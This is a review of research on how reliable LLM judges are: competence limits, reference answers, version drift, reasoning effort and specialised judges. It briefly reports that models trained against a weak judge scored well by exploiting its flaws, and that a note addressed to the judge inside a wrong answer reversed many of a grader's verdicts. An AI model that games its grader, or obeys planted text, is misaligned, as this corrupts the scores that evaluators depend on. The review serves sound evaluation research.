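A judge can have a high AUC without reading any of the answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. The judge scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0.

If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random from the pool of 20, there is an 81% chance that the correct one comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, so the judge ranks them properly. In another 18% of draws, both come from the same question and tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, even though the judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question.

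Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question, where this judge would score 0.5. This requires both correct and wrong answers to each question.

### Testing the model

The answers came from Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, while an automatic system repeatedly revised its instructions. Sonnet scored the answers without influencing the revisions. The researchers also had the judges answer the questions themselves, to measure competence separately. They repeated part of the test with Haiku as the judge:

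| Questions | Judge | Competence | Upper limit on AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (5 options) | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions (free text) | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions (free text) | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

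Sonnet did little better than guessing when it answered research mathematics questions, and its verdicts in that subject were no better than chance. It was a usable judge on factual questions, where pooling would have raised its score from 0.735 to 0.855, above the limit.

Haiku's AUC exceeded the limit on GPQA-Diamond. Each question there had only one answer to grade, so the researchers had to pool answers across questions, which probably inflated the AUC. Haiku may also have been more competent when grading than when answering alone, because a candidate's reasoning can help a judge find the solution. Chen and colleagues suggest that a grading competence of 0.66 would explain the result, but in their formula 0.66 gives an AUC of only 0.773, and Haiku would have needed about 0.69.

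Haiku's other result illustrates shared mistakes better. Haiku answered more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was a worse judge of them, and it was judging its own answers. If the judge's mistakes always matched the candidate's, ρ would be 1 − c, or 0.367, and the AUC would be 0.633, almost exactly the observed AUC. Noisy scoring could produce the same number, so shared mistakes are only a plausible explanation.

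Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. On mathematics, they answered 8% to 21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they answered 33% to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. However, these figures are pooled, and four of the twelve judge-task combinations exceed the limit the formula would set, so the figures support the broad link between competence and judging better than they support the formula.

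An evaluator who wants to apply the test needs to measure the judge's competence accurately. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% on the questions it answered, but 62.6% if the unanswered questions counted as unsolved. On newer questions of similar difficulty, which were less likely to be in its training data, its accuracy was 54.7%. Using the 84% figure would raise the upper limit on its AUC from 0.751 to 0.893.

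### A judge that did worse than random choice

Chen and colleagues then let judges control the revision process. At each step, the system proposed new instructions for the answering model, and a gate decided whether to keep them. The gate used an answer key, a judge's scores or random choice. These are the final accuracies:

| Gate | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 36.3% | 90.8% |
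| Random choice | 35.0% | 87.5% |
| Judge with an AUC not reliably above 0.5 | 23.8% | 84.2% |
| Judge with an AUC reliably above 0.5 | not tested | 82.5% |

The mathematics judge had an AUC of 0.425, so it slightly favoured wrong answers over correct ones. Even a slight bias can do a lot of damage when the system builds each revision on the last one the judge approved. There were only two runs per gate, but the better of the two runs with the judge (25.0%) ended well below the worse of the two with the random gate (32.5%).

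On factual questions, the judge with the better AUC passed the test and never accepted a harmful revision, but it rejected 44% of the useful ones. It scored below random choice, though the ranges of the three runs overlap.

### Judges that can solve a problem but misjudge it

In the bookstore example, GPT-4 endorsed a wrong total even though it could do the sum. This contradicts the competence model's assumption that a judge uses what it knows.

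*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Models first solved questions from mathematics, science and general knowledge benchmarks, then judged pairs of answers to them, one correct and one wrong. The solve-to-judge gap is the share of solved problems on which a model picks the wrong answer. It ranged from 14% to 37% across twelve models, while random guessing would give 50%.

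Qwen2.5-7B solved one problem correctly but, as a judge, preferred a wrong answer to it. In the problem, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. The wrong answer halved the 4 instead of doubling it, which led to the point (2, 2) and a total of 4. The judge praised the steps of the wrong answer and criticised the right one for using (8, 2), the same point it had found when solving the problem.

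The averages for four general-purpose models show how little solving a problem helped:

| Judge | Problems solved | All pairs misjudged | Solved problems misjudged | All pairs misjudged with the correct answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 40.0% | 37.3% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 35.8% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 5.5% |
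| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 20.6% | 16.0% | 5.6% |

Each model's error rate on problems it had solved was only three to six points lower than its error rate overall. Luck probably explains part of why the drop was so small, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, or guess a multiple-choice answer. But luck wouldn't explain why the error rate fell so much further when the correct answer was in the prompt. Sun and colleagues conclude that models are worse at solving problems while evaluating someone else's answer. The 7B models still misjudged about one pair in six when given the correct answer, so comparing two solutions with a known result is a separate skill from solving the problem.

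As a remedy, Sun and colleagues trained the judge to solve the problem before comparing the answers. The judge earned half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, a separate scoring model decided whether the judge's attempt was closer in quality to the better answer or the worse one. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 pairs, the gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, and average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%.

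Rewarding only the verdict reduced the gap to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%, so the judge had to be trained to use its solution as well as to find it. Training on mathematics alone reduced the gap just as much but lowered agreement with human preferences from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding general knowledge questions and human preferences to the training set raised agreement to 64.3%.

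### Answering before judging

One version of this idea needs no training. The evaluator asks the judge to answer the question in a separate call, then puts that answer into the judging prompt as a reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* on eleven judges, which graded answers from three weaker models one at a time.

They first tested the judges without it, and the judges seemed far better at grading questions they could answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 when grading questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

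Most of that difference may be unrelated to the judge's knowledge. When a strong judge can answer a question, weaker models often can too, so most of the answers it grades on those questions are correct. A judge that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 95 if 90% of the answers were correct and 33 if 20% were. The judges did accept too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

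Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and correctly grading a candidate answer to it, controlling for whether the candidate answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

This is evidence against the competence model. A judge that compared each answer with its own solution would accept too few answers, because it would reject correct ones that it couldn't reach itself, but these judges accepted too many. The most likely reason is that reading a plausible answer changes the judge's own view of the solution, which the first assumption rules out. Qwen's verdict on the graph problem fits this explanation.

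Putting the judge's own answer into the prompt made its verdicts depend more on whether it could answer the question. The correlation measuring this dependence rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved F1 only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker judges too often had a wrong answer as their reference and rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between datasets.

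### Reference answers from experts

A judge that is given a correct reference answer doesn't need to solve the question itself. The ten judges that averaged 96.5% on exam questions were given reference answers, so that figure doesn't measure how well they would grade without them.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much references help. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, each taking about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people assessed whether each of the 1,200 answers was correct. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers that received no clear verdict.

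Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts for three of them when they had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
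| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The pairwise results are better evidence than the F1 scores for the claim that judges depend on being able to answer the question. Every pair contained one correct and one wrong answer, so a judge couldn't gain by accepting everything. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it couldn't answer, and a human reference raised its score to 0.75.

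A judge's own answer helped its grading when the answer was right and usually hurt it when the answer was wrong, as Lin and colleagues also found. Human references helped even on questions the judge could answer, as one would expect if judges don't fully use the knowledge they have.

A weak judge with good references can outperform a strong one without them. When grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. GPT-4o without references had 0.46 and 0.16. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from checking reference answers than from paying for a better judge.

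Model answers that people have checked can serve as references. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers, and 0.46 with no reference. The margins of error for the first two overlap. But a judge whose own answer serves as the reference is more likely to accept its own mistakes elsewhere in the test.

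### When references mislead

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references to reach a wrong conclusion while keeping their style. The average kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 with no reference, mainly because judges rejected correct answers. Judges occasionally noticed the mistake and overruled the reference.

Such mistakes are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

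A reference can also be correct but incomplete. In a set of legal questions from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answer wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but less specific than the official one. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but about 5% of those that human raters had simply marked as correct.

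Facts also change after someone writes the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimated that about 30% of the trivia answers marked wrong in the dataset were factually correct, and that only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. In their development data, a judge given only the references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5.

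A match with a reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader, FactForm, that accepts a match unless the answer contains a clear factual error. If there is no match, it consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias the results in its favour.

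On new answers, FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.082, about half that of the three judges that had only references (0.161 to 0.198). Its average error on wrong answers was 0.073, compared with 0.027 for the strictest of those judges. Feng and colleagues therefore reduced wrong rejections but allowed more wrong acceptances. That is a good tradeoff if the references are known to have gaps, but less so if accepting a false answer is dangerous.

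For tasks with many good answers, a reference can do more harm than good. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries, sentence by sentence. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance:

| In the prompt, besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
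|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and a human-written summary | 0.618 | 70% |

A true sentence may be missing from the human-written summary because its author chose to include something else. The judge apparently treated the omission as a sign of error, even when it could have found the fact in the article. The result was reversed on questions with a single correct answer, where the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference alone and 0.852 with the source material. Part of that difference arises because a correct answer to such a question largely repeats the reference.

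### Missing evidence and missing constraints

Even a capable judge can't grade some answers using only the answer and general knowledge. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the prompt included the passages, the judge pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

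Using a better model didn't make up for leaving out the document. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

Without source material, a judge may fall back on its own belief about the answer. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the question but no source material, it flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong. When they left out the question as well, it flagged only 20%. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject anything different, which is how the competence model describes judging. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of the difference.

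The missing material may be an instruction instead of a fact. Many applications keep requirements such as length and format in a system prompt, separate from the user's request, and a judge that gets only the request can't check them. Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when a model revises its work on the advice of such a judge. They used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can verify. Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements, and after one round they met:

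| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| From a judge without the instructions | 70% |
| None, just a request to revise | 87% |
| From a judge with the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The first judge read only the response, so it had less information than most real judges. In a smaller test with 300 responses, the judge also saw the user's request with its requirements removed. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, whereas simply asking the model to revise, without feedback, raised it by about 6. Feedback from a poorly informed judge did harm mostly because the model changed things that were already right.

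Even when the judge had the full instructions, its feedback was barely better than none. Its reports still contained many false complaints, and the model acted on those too.

Adding more text to the prompt can make the judge less reliable. Giving it a source for a different question raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. Asking it to restate a long source before judging lowered its accuracy on summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

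The judge found almost as many errors with only the relevant part of the right source as with all of it. Given the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

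## How the choice of judge model changes results

### When scores move but the answers don't

Replacing an LLM judge can change a model's score even when the model's answers stay the same. Even two equally accurate judges will give different scores if one's mistakes are mostly accepting wrong answers and the other's are mostly rejecting correct ones.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases, do worse on one part of the test, or write its verdicts in a form that the parser reads differently. They followed two upgrade paths that an evaluator might take. One ran through four sizes of the open model Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters), and the other through four successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). Two other models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro,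 served as reference judges.

| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (varied requests) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (user votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical questions, three grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

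Each path has three steps, and the researchers ran 18 tests to cover every step on the three pairwise datasets. Each test used only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found a reliable gain only for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

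A step that fails such a test may still be a small improvement. Qwen3 gained about six points on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters, in two steps that were each too small to pass alone. Judge's Verdict could hardly have shown an improvement, because its labels are so noisy. The human raters had a kappa of only 0.562 there, while the best judge had 0.620.

No judge did best on every dataset, but sensitivity to answer order fell as accuracy rose. On LLMBar, the flip rate was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. But M2.7, the newest MiniMax model, had the highest flip rate of that group.

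### What a version change can do

A judge model can change without the evaluator choosing to replace it, because some providers' model names are aliases that can later point to a different version. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 judges on Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1,000, including five pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. The average score differed between versions in all five pairs, by up to 133 points. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have seen its average score fall by 133 points even if the second group wrote just as well.

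The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but ordinary correlation ignores a uniform shift in scores.

A shift in the average is also the easiest kind of change to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish it from a change in the order of the items and from a loss of resolution, where the judge gives nearly everything the same score. They took three pairs of open models with fixed weights and had them score machine-learning research proposals whose flaws human reviewers had already identified. The table gives changes in standard deviations:

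| Version change | Shift in average score | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so someone who read a few of its replies might not have noticed the problem. The failure was specific to this combination of model, prompt and task. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version could still tell good work from bad on code reviews.

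Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change as mainly a shift in the average, but a pure shift would have left the top 30% of proposals the same, and 37% of that group changed. Ties and random variation explain some of the turnover, but an evaluator who uses the scores to select proposals should probably treat this as a change of order too. No formula can undo a change of order, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones. The new Qwen and Gemma versions also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, so correcting their scores to match the old versions' would lose that improvement.

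Differences between judges matter less when the models being compared are far apart in performance. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small judges from different developers regraded three models' answers to 615 business questions, and the choice of judge did not significantly change the comparison. Such agreement is fairly easy to get with only three models to compare.

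### Ten judges on the same answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the largest source of variation among the design choices they tested. In their exam-grading task, changing the model moved leniency by 23 points on average, compared with 18 for changing the prompt and 2 for changing the reasoning effort. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Their error counts and leniency figures imply these results for five of the ten:

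| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Effect on Gemini's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | −0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 |

The two Claude models made the same number of errors, but Sonnet would have given Gemini a score 1.5 points higher than the other Claude model would have. The scores that GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash would have given differ by more than six points.

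On the answers where nearly all set-ups agreed, the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances ranged from 0% for three OpenAI models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but GPT-5.5's figure is based on only five errors. The evidence for Gemini's leniency is stronger, because 187 of its 214 errors were on the 47 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, and 97% of those errors were also wrongful acceptances. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so favouritism between related models may be part of the cause.

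The model also mattered most for sentiment ratings, where changing it moved the average bias by 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. For toxicity, the rating scale had a larger effect (0.19 points) than the model (0.15). The model had the largest effect only after the misleading −3 to 3 scale was removed.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no model that was consistently best at rating. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five models ranked first at least once for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two. On sentiment, the models' average errors were all between 0.34 and 0.41 points, so close that almost any change could reorder them. An evaluator therefore loses little by picking a model that isn't the best, but when a paper names a best judge after testing a single prompt and scale, the result mostly reflects that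 prompt and scale.

### Reasoning effort with and without a reference answer

Lowering the reasoning effort hardly changed the exam verdicts on average. Average accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low effort, while leniency was 69% at medium and 67% at low. Some individual models changed more than the averages did. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, made 70 errors at medium effort and 88 at low effort.

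Those judges were given the correct answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers, which takes little reasoning. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on JudgeBench without giving them the correct answer. GPT-5.6 picked the correct answer 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6% to 84.0%.

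Subramanian also tested 14 decision models. These return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so they can't work through a problem step by step. Their accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. When the prompt included a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A reference answer can apparently replace most of the judge's reasoning on such questions.

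So the result from the exam task would probably not hold for hard questions without a reference, at least if the evaluator switches reasoning off. Reducing reasoning may be safer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort on the same JudgeBench pairs without a reference, and it also scored 93.1%. This is only weak evidence, because Subramanian's provider did not say which variant of GPT-5.6 it supplied.

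How much reasoning helps a judge depends on the task. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), it helps when judges have to check intermediate steps, as in mathematics and code. It adds little on simple factual questions and sometimes hurts by bringing in irrelevant considerations. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges on records of AI agents operating a computer, reports better judging at higher reasoning effort on most measures. But the judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, and more reasoning generally made two of the GPT-5.6 models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible. On a limited budget, a smaller model at higher effort often did better than a larger one at lower effort.

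Low reasoning effort is riskier when the judge's verdicts are used for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning at low, medium or high effort, then used them to train other models. Models trained with the low-effort judge earned high scores from it sooner, but more by exploiting its weaknesses. High effort produced the best models on average. Training pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, so it can expose judging mistakes that would rarely matter in a one-off evaluation.

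### General, reasoning and specialised judges

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of judge on the same pairs, including general models, Jev (a decision model from the company TypeSafe), and Skywork-Reward-V2 (a reward model). A reward model learns from preference data to give each answer a numerical score and uses no rubric.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General, no reasoning | 90.9% | 71.7% |
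| Qwen3.5 27B | General, reasoning off | 90.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General, low reasoning effort | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General, low reasoning effort | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Reward model | 94.0% | 71.1% |

On RewardBench, a set of fairly ordinary preference pairs, the six judges score within four points of each other and the reward model comes first. On JudgeBench their scores span 22 points, and both reasoning models are well ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to whether the judge can see the right verdict in the text or has to work it out. Jev and GPT-6 both found the better program at least 99% of the time when a bug was visible in the code, but Jev was 21 points behind GPT-6 on one set of coding problems where the judge had to trace what a program does.

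Jev's advantage is its price, which was about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6. GPT-6 cost 277 times as much but offers very little extra benefit for checking whether a reply is polite or refuses a harmful request.

The kinds of judge score closer together on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers and random guessing would score 25%. In Subramanian's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 88.5%, and GPT-5.6 scored 87.8% with reasoning and 82.7% without. The best decision model, DReX-Max, scored 87.0%, but the worst scored 57.3%, so knowing that a judge is a decision model tells you little about how good it is.

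### What specialised training gains, and where it fails to carry over

Developers can also train a general model further on examples of judging, which helps small models. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.1% on RewardBench before any such training, and the four specialised versions scored between 84.9% and 88.2%.

Three of the four gained less on questions with verifiable answers. RISE-Judge, trained on 40,000 pairs, improved by 9.1 points on RewardBench but by only 2.4, to 59.1%, on PPE Correctness, a test of objective correctness. The fourth, which Sun and colleagues trained to solve each problem before judging, gained 8.8 points on PPE Correctness and 6.9 on RewardBench. Gains can be uneven in larger models too. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Skywork-Critic-70B, a specialised judge, beat the general model Llama 3.3 70B by six points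 on RewardBench (90.5% to 84.5%) but by less than three on JudgeBench (65.8% to 63.1%). DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model of the same size, scored slightly higher than the specialist on JudgeBench, at 67.1%.

This is probably because preference data teaches a judge what good answers usually look like but doesn't help it solve problems it couldn't solve before. It can also leave the judge vulnerable to wrong answers that resemble good ones. When Li and colleagues used pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately, Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6.

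Training can also teach a judge a shortcut that works only on the training material. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. Training raised the accuracy of two Qwen models from 5.5% and 51.4% to nearly 100%. The researchers then altered the records without changing the faulty step, and the trained judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. Before training, the alterations had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. Testing the judges on unaltered held-out records would not have revealed the shortcut.

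A judge trained on today's answers may also become less reliable as new models appear. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most trained judges had trouble with answers from newer models, and less trouble with answers from older ones. This is a problem because judges are mainly used to evaluate new models. All the trained judges also did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training.

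Some specialised judges do generalise across benchmarks. *FairJudge* (2026) reports strong results on three benchmarks for judges with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on transcripts of debates between several models, using only debates that ended in the correct verdict, and then rewarded it for correct verdicts and useful discussion. The trained model scored 91.3% on RewardBench and 74.5% on JudgeBench, ahead of every larger judge in their comparison. The comparison leaves out the original Qwen3-14B, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. Further training on 200 to 500 labelled examples related to each benchmark added 1 to 3.5 points.

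Specialised training therefore makes most sense for a narrow, stable task with many items to judge and some labelled examples. For hard questions without reference answers, a general reasoning model is the better starting point.

### Choosing a judge and keeping it fixed

Evaluators can use public leaderboards to shortlist judge models. Subramanian found that decision models' ranks on two general leaderboards closely tracked their accuracy as judges, even though neither leaderboard includes judging tasks. Evaluators still need labelled items from the actual task to make the final choice, because the best judge on one dataset may not be the best on another. They should test each candidate with the prompt, scale and reference material that the real evaluation will use.

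A small lead on a small sample is weak evidence that one judge model is better than another. Suppose two judges grade 200 answers as correct or incorrect and disagree on 20, with one right on 14 of those and the other on 6. The first leads by four percentage points, but if the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than one time in ten. It may be wiser to choose the cheaper judge or to label more items on which the two disagree, since items on which they agree don't show which is more accurate.

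An evaluator should not choose a judge on accuracy alone. The evaluator should count wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately and decide which does more harm. They should also test pairwise judges with the answers swapped, and check that judges that give scores use more than one or two values. If the people or models being graded have something to gain, the evaluator should also test whether text in an answer can influence the judge. Mercury-Decide had the highest accuracy of Subramanian's 14 decision models on LLMBar, but a note addressed to the judge, added to the wrong answer, reversed 49% of its correct verdicts on LLMBar and JudgeBench and none of DReX-Max's.

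The judge should stay the same for the whole comparison. That means using a dated model version instead of an alias where the provider offers one, and recording the prompt, settings and parser. A change in the instructions can look just like a change of model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a drifting judge by using a smaller model in some tests and, in others, by telling the same model to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

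The evaluator also needs a fixed set of old answers to regrade after any change, and at regular intervals if the provider can change the model unannounced. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change took about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 judgments and a set order of checks. If the scores have bunched together, the evaluator shouldn't use the new judge as it is. If the ranking of the items has changed more than it does when one version grades them twice, everything needs regrading. If only the average has moved, correcting for the shift is enough. The set should include ordinary items as well as clear successes and failures, because Gemma's shift towards strictness was 0.30 standard deviations on a specially assembled set and 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

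All of this requires keeping the candidate answers as well as their scores. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model could grade the English essays. When an evaluator loses a judge this way, a replacement can regrade every model in the comparison only if the evaluator has kept the old answers.

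## How difficult, ambiguous and expert tasks weaken judging

A judge that is reliable on simple questions may be unreliable on complex ones. But "complex" covers several kinds of difficulty, and they lead to different mistakes:

| Source of difficulty | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The question is hard to solve | A research problem in mathematics | The judge has no correct answer of its own to compare with |
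| The answer is hard to check | A three-page proof with a gap in the middle | The judge accepts the proof because most of the steps are sound |
| People disagree about the criterion | How toxic a sarcastic remark is | No single verdict is right |
| The task needs specialist knowledge | A diet plan for someone with kidney disease | The judge accepts advice that a dietitian would question |
| The input is long or crowded | A record of 50 actions by an AI agent, with a detailed rubric | The judge misses a detail or relies on a superficial cue |

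One task can have several of these difficulties at once, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, a reference answer greatly helps a judge that can't solve the question, but it can't settle how toxic a remark is when people disagree.

### Criteria on which people disagree

In the sentence ratings that Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected, people agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and the judges had more trouble with it too:

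| | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Judge set-ups with an average error above half a point | 3% | 83% |
| Cases where changing one design choice moved the average rating by more than 0.2 points | 3% | 28% |
| Agreement among judge set-ups (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Some of the difference comes from the misleading −3 to 3 scale. When that scale is excluded, changing the scale moved the average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points, about the same as for sentiment (0.06). But the −3 to 3 scale can't explain most of the large errors on individual sentences, because 83% of the toxicity set-ups produced such errors and only a quarter used that scale.

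People agreed with each other less closely on toxicity than on sentiment, but the judges agreed almost equally closely on both. Comparing only the judges' ratings would therefore not have revealed that toxicity was the more contested criterion. The judges were still much better than two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API. The judges' average bias was 0.16 points, while the classifiers rated the sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points too low on average, respectively.

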